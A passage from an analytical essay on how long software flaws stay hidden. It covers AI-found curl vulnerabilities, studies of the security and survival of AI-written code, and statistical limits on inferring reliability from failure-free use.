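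AISLE says its six finds support its view that a well-designed system can outperform a more powerful model. AISLE sells such a system, and the comparison is uneven because it had been searching curl since autumn 2025, while the Mythos result came from one scan. In early June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits also spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and found 22 issues. The maintainers had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability by the time of Stenberg's email of 12 June 2026.

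The maintainers were so overloaded that they accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Reports resumed in August, and Stenberg (2026) announced the October batch in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. One of the 22 was curl's first high-severity flaw in three years. A researcher at Anthropic found it with OSS Scanner, the company's opt-in service for open-source projects.

On 5 November OSS Scanner sent the maintainers 45 more claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives their verdicts:

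| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing, so Stenberg considered their quality high, though he thought their labels greatly overstated the problems.

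Only 11 per cent of the claims were vulnerabilities, below the average for reports in 2026, and 80 per cent were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43 per cent earlier in the year. Vulnerabilities may have been getting scarcer, but the maintainers had also recently raised their standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which would also lower the share of claims classed as vulnerabilities.

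The type of mistake has changed more clearly. Stenberg worked out that 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026, or 17 per cent, would probably not exist in a memory-safe language, compared with 37.5 per cent of all the flaws known in January. Fuzzers with sanitizers are good at catching memory errors, so years of fuzzing may have left mostly logic errors. AI models may also be better than earlier tools at finding logic errors.

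These finds raised the number of known flaws in old releases. In July 2025 the worst release, from the end of 2013, had 87 known vulnerabilities. By June 2026 it had 101, according to *A curl mountain movie* (Stenberg, 2026). Version 8.18.0 had no known vulnerabilities when it came out in January 2026, but by October it had at least ten, including the 25-year-old certificate flaw.

### Bugs that no user ever met

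Stenberg observed that AI tools tend to find problems no user has run into. Users usually report a bug after curl does something they did not expect. A model may instead combine options in a sequence that no real program is likely to use, or in one that goes wrong every time, so any programmer who tried it would notice at once and change their program. Stenberg argued that publishing such problems as vulnerabilities protects nobody and makes work for everyone who has to respond.

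His argument is persuasive for ordinary bugs, especially in a program with so many users. If a bug caused one visible failure a year per million installations, thirty billion installations would produce 30,000 failures a year, and somebody would almost certainly report it. A bug that went 25 years without a report probably caused far fewer, so for ordinary bugs a long hidden time is usually a sign of little harm. Adams used similar reasoning when he advised IBM's customers to leave most newly found defects alone until they caused trouble.

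It is weaker evidence about bugs whose effects are hard to see. The certificate flaw may have sent some requests under the wrong identity without anyone noticing, because the transfers still worked.

The danger of a vulnerability depends largely on who controls the unusual conditions that trigger it. The certificate flaw requires a program to change its key and then contact the same server again, which an attacker usually cannot force. Debian's *CVE-2026-8932* calls the flaw a "minor issue" and postpones the fix for some older versions, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8932* rates it "Important".

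A malicious server creates most of the unusual conditions that trigger October's high-severity flaw. If the server interrupts an upload in a certain way, libcurl can later use memory it has already freed and, in the worst case, run code that the server sent. Ordinary servers would have little reason to do this, so users had probably never encountered this bug either. Stenberg considers a successful attack extremely difficult and a crash much more likely, but the flaw was still the most serious of the year. It was less than two years old, as curl's list of serious vulnerabilities dates it to version 8.12.0.

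The age data also depends on which bugs the maintainers judge harmful enough to count as vulnerabilities, because they record ages only for those. The averages will therefore leave out the 36 ordinary bugs from November's scan, however old they were. Twenty years ago the maintainers silently fixed many small problems of a kind that later counted as vulnerabilities, and in 2026 they began to reject more of them again. If the rejected problems tend to be older or younger than the rest, the median age will change even if the code and the tools do not.

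## The short record of AI-written code

Some of curl's flaws had 25 years to surface, but most code written by AI is less than two years old. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google and Microsoft each disclosed in 2025 that AI wrote over 20 per cent of their new code. By July 2026, AI was writing half of all code, according to *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026).

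Much of the recent growth comes from coding agents, programs in which an AI model edits files and runs commands to complete a task. OpenAI released its agent Codex on 16 May 2025. Eleven weeks later, Codex accounted for 814,522 of the 932,791 pull requests (sets of changes proposed to a project's maintainers) in AIDev, a collection of agents' work on GitHub. By February 2026, about 29 per cent of GitHub repositories used coding agents, according to research cited in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026).

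Most agent-written code was therefore at most about 18 months old in late 2026, and much of it was much younger because output had grown so fast. Of the AI commits that Liu and colleagues tracked up to March 2026, 49 per cent were less than three months old and 6 per cent were more than nine months old. On the curve that Alexopoulos and colleagues fitted to vulnerability lifetimes, about 31 per cent of vulnerabilities are found within 18 months and 6 per cent within three months.

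### Problems that a tool can detect

Liu and colleagues studied 302,579 AI-written commits in 6,299 GitHub projects. They counted a commit only if its record carried an AI tool's mark, such as an agent's account name or a line naming the tool as co-author. They checked 100 of these commits by hand and confirmed 99. The project containing the other commit was no longer available. Such marks can still mislead. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) warns that developers' tools declare this information themselves and that a tool can share its name with a person, as Claude and Devin do.

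The researchers ran static analysers on each changed file before and after the commit. They counted only new problems on lines that the commit had changed. They found 484,366 problems, introduced by 9 per cent of the commits. Most (89.3 per cent) were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but seldom break it. Another 6.0 per cent were correctness problems and 4.7 per cent were security problems. In a hand check of 99 problems, about one in seven was a false alarm.

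The most common correctness problem was a reference to something the program never defines. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, the agent Devin added a call that passed a value named "cache", which did not exist. The program failed whenever it reached that line, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it.

Liu and colleagues then looked for each problem in the latest version of the project:

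| Time since the commit | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| All | 464,900 | 22.7% |

The oldest group has about as many problems left as the youngest, though it would have the fewest if developers removed problems at a steady rate. Problems that survive the first weeks may tend to stay. Another possible explanation is that the researchers searched every branch of each project, including experimental ones. A problem on a branch that the maintainers never merged would be missing from the latest main version even though nobody had fixed it.

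Anyone could have found these problems by running the same free tools. The 22.7 per cent is therefore the share of problems detectable by these tools that developers left in place. The tools mostly look for known patterns and have no description of what the program should do, so they would miss most logic errors, such as curl's reuse of a connection that belonged to another identity. They would also miss many race conditions, missing permission checks, and features that become dangerous only because of how another program uses them, as in Log4Shell.

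Liu and colleagues did not compare AI with human programmers, because an unmarked commit may still contain AI-written code. *SWE-chat* (2026) makes this comparison using records of real coding sessions. In "vibe coding", a person describes what they want and leaves the writing to the AI. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 security findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written only by people and 0.15 for those written jointly. The joint figure suggests that human involvement matters more than whether AI wrote some of the lines. But people may also choose vibe coding for different kinds of program, and these findings also came from a static analyser.

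### Code that nobody has changed

Some people feared that developers would merge agents' code quickly and soon have to rewrite it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested this on 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects. They compared agent-written and human-written code within the same project, because some projects change their code much more often than others. They followed each line from its merge until somebody changed or deleted it, or until 31 December 2025. Lines still unmodified on that date are right-censored. Every line was merged at least five months before then.

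By the end, developers had modified 28.0 per cent of the agents' lines and 34.5 per cent of the human lines. Adjusted for project and pull request size, the hazard ratio was 0.83, so at any given time an agent's unmodified line was about 17 per cent less likely to change than a human's unmodified line in the same project.

These figures give every pull request equal weight, and weighting by line instead can change the result. In the researchers' example, one pull request adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. Developers have then modified 91 per cent of the lines but only 1 per cent of the pull requests. When Rahman and colleagues gave each line equal weight, the difference between agents and people was no longer statistically significant.

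Lines from GitHub Copilot and Codex lasted longer than human-written lines, while Devin's lasted about as long as human-written ones. There were too few pull requests from Cursor and Claude Code to judge. A check of 325 pull requests attributed to agents found 20 in which people had made all the substantial changes. Even so, the data don't support the idea that agents' code is disposable.

They are much weaker evidence that the code is sound. A line may stay unmodified because it works, because nobody runs it, or because nobody has examined it closely enough to find the mistake, as with TimSort's incomplete check, which stayed in Python for 13 years. Developers also change test files less often, and Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code put 35.6 per cent of their lines in test files, compared with 24.1 per cent for people. Adjusting for this and for each file's history reduced the difference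 but did not remove it.

Rahman and colleagues reasoned that if agents' code lasted only because its defects surfaced late, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes to it than of the changes to people's code. The share was 35.6 per cent for agents and 32.5 per cent for people, a difference too small to be clear. They classified the changes by keywords in their commit messages and did not check the results by hand. The test also covers only defects that surfaced by the end of 2025, so a defect that takes four years to find would not appear in either group.

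In another study, cited by Rahman and colleagues, a later pull request fixed agents' work within 30 days in 3.68 per cent of cases, compared with 2.34 per cent for people's work.

More than three quarters of the problems in Liu and colleagues' data disappeared, most of them within months, but developers modified only 28 per cent of agents' lines in Rahman and colleagues' data. Developers may fix the lines that a tool flags and leave the rest alone. Unmerged branches could also explain part of the gap, because Rahman and colleagues followed only merged code. If so, many of the problems that Liu and colleagues counted were never in code that people used.

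### CVEs traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced into real software. Its newest count, for May 2025 to 24 March 2026, is 78, of which 43 are of high or critical severity. The researchers start from public security advisories, find the commit that fixed each flaw, and use "git blame" to trace the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them, as SZZ does. If that commit carries an AI tool's mark, a language model checks whether it caused the flaw.

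The monthly number rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, links the rise to the growing amount of AI code and says that Claude Code alone made over 4 per cent of public GitHub commits in February. People were also searching harder for flaws in those months, which would raise the count even if AI wrote no more code.

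Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or about 400 to 700 cases. Some tools leave no mark, including Copilot's inline completions, and some developers remove the marks. The AI assistant OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories and its developers rely heavily on vibe coding, but the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases there. The count also leaves out closed-source code and flaws without a public fix, according to Vibe Security Radar.

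The tracing method probably misses more cases. Zhao gives the example of an agent that builds something without authentication, the step that checks who a user is. The fix for such a flaw may only add code, in which case this method can't trace the flaw.

The count also omits every flaw that nobody has found yet. Vulnerabilities last about four years on average, so most of those fixed in early 2026 were probably introduced before agents were in wide use. Finding only 78 in a scan of 46,831 advisories is therefore little reassurance. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao warns against treating the count as a ratio, because the researchers did not show that people wrote the rest.

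In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Zhao says that models tend to repeat the same mistakes, so someone who finds a flaw in one project can search thousands of others for it. Such searches could shorten the time that flaws in AI-written code stay hidden, but they would help attackers as much as maintainers.

### How often models write insecure code

Researchers can test whether a model avoids known mistakes without waiting years. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a test called SusVibes from 186 features of real open-source projects. A programmer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability that was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention security. They then ran separate tests to check whether the new version worked and whether it was secure.

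The best-performing combination was the agent program SWE-agent with the model Claude Sonnet 4; 57 per cent of its solutions worked, but only 11.8 per cent were also secure. Telling agents which kind of weakness to avoid made the code more secure, but fewer solutions worked.

The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version of the test on newer models. The table combines its figures with later ones that Hyrax (2026) reports from the same ranking:

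| Agent and model | Tested | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2026 | 55.3% | 7.8% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 84.9% | 11.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 59.8% | 19.0% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | by June 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% |

About 72 per cent of GPT-5.5's working solutions failed the security tests, so ordinary use would probably not reveal their flaws.

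However, SusVibes cannot show that AI writes less secure code than people do. Zhao and colleagues chose only features that a person had implemented insecurely, so the original programmers would have scored zero. The low scores show that models often repeat human mistakes on difficult tasks, but a typical task has fewer opportunities for such mistakes.

Scores are higher on the 80 tasks in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). GPT-5.5 passed 68 per cent of the security checks, the best of eleven new models, while six of the others scored between 50 and 53 per cent. The average for more than 100 models over four years was 56 per cent, with no overall improvement. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* that by October Claude and GPT-6 models led the ranking and progress was slow. Veracode and Endor Labs sell security products,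 so they have an interest in showing that AI code needs checking.

All these tests score code as the model first writes it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) points out that developers may fix such code in review, so a vulnerable draft does not always become a vulnerable program. In vibe coding, though, that review may not happen.

### The case that AI code is better checked

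AI can also do much of the checking. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that 23 per cent of agents' commits changed test files, compared with 13 per cent of human commits. Models can search new code for vulnerabilities before its release, as Big Sleep did with SQLite, and they can write machine-checked proofs, which few projects had the resources to write before. A team that uses all these methods could examine a new program more thoroughly than most human-written programs have ever been examined.

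*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that in real projects, commits by Claude Code, OpenHands and Aider preceded human bug fixes only 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as chance would predict. If agents were introducing many bugs that people then had to repair, the ratio should be above one. The paper attributes the low ratio to developers giving these agents mostly bug fixes and maintenance, so it may reflect the choice of task more than the quality of the code. The ratio would also exclude cases in which one agent repaired another's mistake.

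More tests do not necessarily mean more independent checks. A model that misunderstands what a feature should do may write the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test, and the test will pass. People also have less time to review code that is written so quickly. In an Anthropic project to build a C compiler, Claude added nearly 500,000 lines in a few weeks, and Liu and colleagues doubt that anyone could review code thoroughly at that pace.

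The case for better checking is therefore strongest for projects that check code with searches, proofs or tests independent of the model that wrote it. The case is weak for the vibe-coded commits in *SWE-chat*, which had about four times as many security findings per line as human-written commits.

### curl in Rust

In autumn 2026, two AI-written versions of curl appeared in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. The first was urlx. The second was published in November, and its developers said it had cost $8,600. Stenberg counted about 340,000 lines of Rust in it. Agents had produced the code in a little over three weeks by converting curl's C code and correcting the result until it passed curl's tests.

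Agents could do this so quickly because curl already had thousands of test cases, detailed documentation, and hundreds of open-source programs that used it as a library. Few new programs start with such good tests. But the tests cover only what curl's maintainers thought to check, and the 25-year-old certificate flaw had passed them for years. The agents would have copied any similar flaw remaining in that part of the code if they converted it faithfully, and they may have introduced a new one if they changed its behaviour in a case that no test covers.

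During those three weeks, curl's maintainers fixed a little over 200 bugs and a few vulnerabilities, and Stenberg says neither Rust version has these fixes. Rust alone would not make up for the missing fixes, since few of curl's 2026 vulnerabilities were memory errors. The new versions also have almost no history of use. Stenberg says a new alternative might prove as stable as curl, and writes that "in a few decades we will know if they could".

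The conversion also makes defect lifetimes harder to measure. A mistake carried over from curl's 2001 code would appear to be only a few weeks old in the Rust project's history. An SZZ program would date it to the agent's commit, and a study of AI-written code would count it as a new AI mistake found quickly.

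## What the absence of reported problems shows about code

A team that has run AI-written code for six months without trouble may conclude it can trust the code. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely it is that a flaw would have surfaced by then.

### Six quiet months

Alexopoulos and colleagues fitted a curve to vulnerability lifetimes, which had a mean of 1,501 days. On that curve, 11 per cent of the vulnerabilities that people eventually find are discovered within 180 days. If the team's program has a vulnerability, there is therefore roughly an 89 per cent chance that nobody has found it yet.

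Suppose the team starts with even odds that the code has one such vulnerability or none. Out of 200 programs like this, 100 have a vulnerability. After 180 days, people have found 11 of these, so 189 programs still have a clean record, and 89 of those (47 per cent) have a vulnerability. The same calculation for longer periods gives:

| Time without a reported vulnerability | Share found by then | Chance that a quiet program has one |
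|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% |
| 180 days | 11% | 47% |
| 1 year | 22% | 44% |
| 5 years | 70% | 23% |

Six months without a reported vulnerability should barely change the team's opinion. If each vulnerability surfaced independently at this rate, even a program with ten of them would have about a 30 per cent chance of going 180 days without anyone finding one.

These figures are based on the assumptions that people use the program and search it for flaws as much as they do the eleven well-known projects behind the curve, that a flaw is equally likely to be found on any day, and that whoever finds it reports it. Most new programs get less attention than those projects. If a program with few users gets a tenth as much, 180 days without a report are equivalent to only 18, and the chance of a vulnerability falls from 50 to 49.7 per cent. The curve also leaves out vulnerabilities that nobody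 has found yet, a problem known as censoring, so a lack of reports is less reassuring than the table suggests.

Faster bug hunting with AI has the opposite effect. If people now find flaws ten times as fast, six months without a reported problem are as much evidence as five years on the old curve, and the chance falls to 23 per cent. But this helps only if somebody searches the program. Much of the published AI bug hunting has covered widely used projects such as curl and the Linux kernel, while a small company's private program may not be searched unless the company runs a search itself.

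A lack of reports is also stronger evidence against ordinary bugs than against vulnerabilities, because ordinary bugs often have visible symptoms. In Qu's kernel data, developers fixed 57 per cent of known bugs within a year. At that rate, a year without reports would lower a 50 per cent chance of a bug to 30 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for a vulnerability.

### Counting uses without a failure

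The team may care more about how often the code will fail than about whether it has a flaw. Under the statistical "rule of three", if *n* independent attempts produce no failure, the failure rate is at most about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 per cent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

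The rule follows from the probability of seeing no failures. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. At any higher failure rate, the chance of at least one failure would have been more than 95 per cent.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of damage to a major blood vessel. Depending on the number of patients in a series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

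If a program is used 3,000 times without failing, that supports a claim that it fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. A busy website could get that many successful uses in minutes. For a program that runs continuously on one machine, 180 days without a failure show only that it fails less often than about once every 60 days.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long such a program is likely to keep working. For an observer who starts with no opinion about its reliability, they derived:

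chance of lasting another *t* hours = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

Here *t*₀ is the time the program has already run without failing. After 180 days without a failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 180, but the team can be 95 per cent sure only that it will run for about nine more.

### The limits of testing

Some systems need to be far more reliable than any test can show. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By their formula, an observer with no prior opinion would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to conclude that the next billion had an even chance of being failure-free.

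Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see it fail once:

| Copies running at the same time | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
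| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from past failures and fixes, have the same problem. Butler and Finelli fitted one to test data from six programs and estimated how many bugs testers would have to remove before the model predicted the required reliability. Finding just the last of those bugs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

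Computers have become much faster since then. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) says that testers can now simulate far more use, but that this makes other doubts more important, such as whether the test can recognise a wrong result. Tests that looked only for crashes could miss Heartbleed because it could return the wrong data without causing a crash.

They also corrected readers who thought their work set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Few AI-written programs need to be as reliable as flight controls, and for many, testing can show as much reliability as their users ordinarily need.

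### After failures and repairs

The rule of three applies only to a program that has not failed. Many new programs fail in their first weeks, and then people repair them. Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case limit covers these programs. If a program started with *N* bugs, its expected failure rate after a total time *t* in use is at most *N* ÷ (e × *t*).

A 10,000-line program with three bugs per thousand lines, the low end of the estimates in the first section, starts with 30 bugs. After six months on one machine, the limit is 30 ÷ (2.718 × 0.5), or about 22 failures a year. If 100 machines run the program for six months, the total use is 50 years, and the limit for each machine falls to 0.22 failures a year, or one every four and a half years. Together, the 100 machines could still have 22 failures a year. More users make the program more reliable for each of them, but they don't lower the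 limit on total failures.

The limit is usually higher than the actual failure rate, because real bugs don't all have the worst possible rate. If their rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the limit is about four times the actual rate. But it can also be too low, because Bishop and Bloomfield assume that somebody correctly fixes each bug the first time it causes a failure. If people typically need to see five failures before they find the cause, the limit is five times as high. This may happen with vibe-coded programs whose owners cannot read the code.

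### New uses and hostile inputs

All these calculations assume that people will go on using the program as they have so far. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, shows how much a change in use can matter. In his example, a program runs one section of code every time and then one of two branches. All three parts are the same length and equally likely to contain a bug. During testing, 99 per cent of runs take the first branch and 1 per cent the second. Later users split evenly between the two branches.

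The second branch now runs 50 times as often, so any bug in it may cause failures 50 times as often. The worst-case failure rate for the whole program rises about 17-fold, although nobody has changed the code. If the testers had split their runs evenly between the branches, the worst case would have stayed the same however users behaved.

A single new input can invalidate a good record. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe software that stops doing its normal job when a certain combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The maintainers' records of normal operation usually leave this mode out, so they can show a long failure-free history. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail, even though every other input is the same as before.

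A program's developers may not know everything it depends on, either. In another case that Ladkin and Littlewood report, a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

A low failure rate in ordinary use doesn't limit how often an attack will succeed, because attackers look for inputs that are missing from the record of past use. If ordinary use triggers a bug once in a billion times, a million uses without a failure are no surprise, but an attacker who knows the right input may be able to trigger it every time. The Heartbleed, Shellshock and Log4Shell vulnerabilities were all in software that worked well for millions of people.

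### Programs written by the same model

Combining the records of many AI-written programs may not make up for the short history of each one. A thousand programs that have each run for six months without a reported problem have 500 years of use between them, but if one model wrote them all, they may have the same flaws.

Programs can share flaws even when different people write them. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, each of which was run on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 per cent of them. Joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently, in which case any two would have failed together on only about one input in two million. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so if one programmer's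 version fails on an input, another's is likely to fail on it too.

Butler and Finelli also show that testing can easily miss a dependence between the versions' failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures are a thousand times as common as they would be if the versions failed independently. Testers could run the versions for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure.

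Both arguments are about human programmers, but programs written by a single AI model are even more likely to share flaws if, as Zhao of Georgia Tech says, models tend to repeat the same mistakes. If each of 1,000 programs has an independent 1 per cent chance of a certain flaw, about ten will have it. If the flaw instead comes from a mistake the model tends to repeat, there might be a 99 per cent chance that none of the programs has it and a 1 per cent chance that all of them do. The average number of flawed programs is ten in both cases, but in the second an attacker who finds the flaw in one program can use it against all 1,000.

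People also have more chances to find a shared flaw. If different people test the 1,000 programs in different ways, any of them could discover it, so no reports from the whole group is better evidence against the flaw than no report from one person. But if nobody tries the unusual input that triggers it, more programs without reported problems add little evidence.

A model's past successes are also weaker evidence than they may seem. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that it will succeed again is:

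(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

After ten successes out of ten, this is 11 ÷ 12, or 92 per cent. For an AI model, *n* could soon be in the thousands, which would make the next success look almost certain. But only programs known to be sound count as successes, and a few months without a reported problem do not show that a program is sound. The formula also assumes that the next program is similar to the earlier ones. AI companies replace their models often, so by the time one model has a long record, developers may be using another.

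### When silence is good evidence

A good record still has some value. Littlewood and Strigini themselves cite US telephone switches, which ran complex software and reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Years of use on many machines demonstrated this reliability, which nobody could have done in advance.

Some safety standards accept such evidence under the name "proven in use". IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) sets conditions for using this argument to justify existing software at the lower two of its four safety levels. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also includes a "proven in use argument" in its standard for cars, *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes*.

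For continuously running software at the second IEC level, the chance of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes three million failure-free hours. That is 342 years on one machine, but about four months on 1,000 machines. A new program with enough users could therefore collect the necessary hours quickly.

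Failure-free hours count only if the operators detect every failure and future use matches the recorded use. Ladkin and Littlewood doubt that most companies can show this. They describe a customer who has 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, which would be more than enough for the third level if the simple formula applied. They think it does not, because the system's inputs from start-up to shut-down form such long and varied sequences that hardly any will occur again. Their standard is very strict, and a long record of varied, well-monitored use is still a good reason for more confidence, even if nobody can turn it into an exact failure rate.

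An absence of reported problems is also more reassuring when there was already good reason to think the program had no bug. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, extended their method to programs that are unlikely to have any defect. Suppose a proof or a thorough review has reduced the chance of a bug to 1 per cent. The program can run for six months without failing and then fail in the next six only if it has a bug that causes no failure in the first period but causes one in the second. If the program has a bug, the chance of that sequence is at most one in four, whatever the bug's failure rate. The overall chance of failure is therefore at most about 0.25 per cent. For an observer with no prior opinion, it would be 50 per cent.

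A strong search can provide much of this confidence without a long wait. Suppose somebody examines each of the 200 programs, 100 of which have a vulnerability, with a method that finds such a flaw 80 per cent of the time. The search finds 80 of the vulnerabilities. It finds nothing in the other 120 programs, but 20 of them have a vulnerability, so a clean result lowers the chance that a program has one from 50 to about 17 per cent. On the curve for vulnerability lifetimes, it would take 6.6 years without a report to lower the chance as much.

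A second, equally good and independent search would lower the chance to about 4 per cent. Running the same tool again might not lower it at all, because the tool may miss the same 20 flaws.

It is hard to know whether a search really finds 80 per cent of flaws. Testers can plant known flaws in a program and count how many a tool finds, as the organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did, but real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. The rate also depends on the type of flaw, so a tool that is excellent at finding memory errors may find few logic errors like curl's certificate flaw. If it would find only 10 per cent of such flaws, a clean result lowers the probability that the code contains one from 50 to 47 per cent, about the same as six months without a reported problem.
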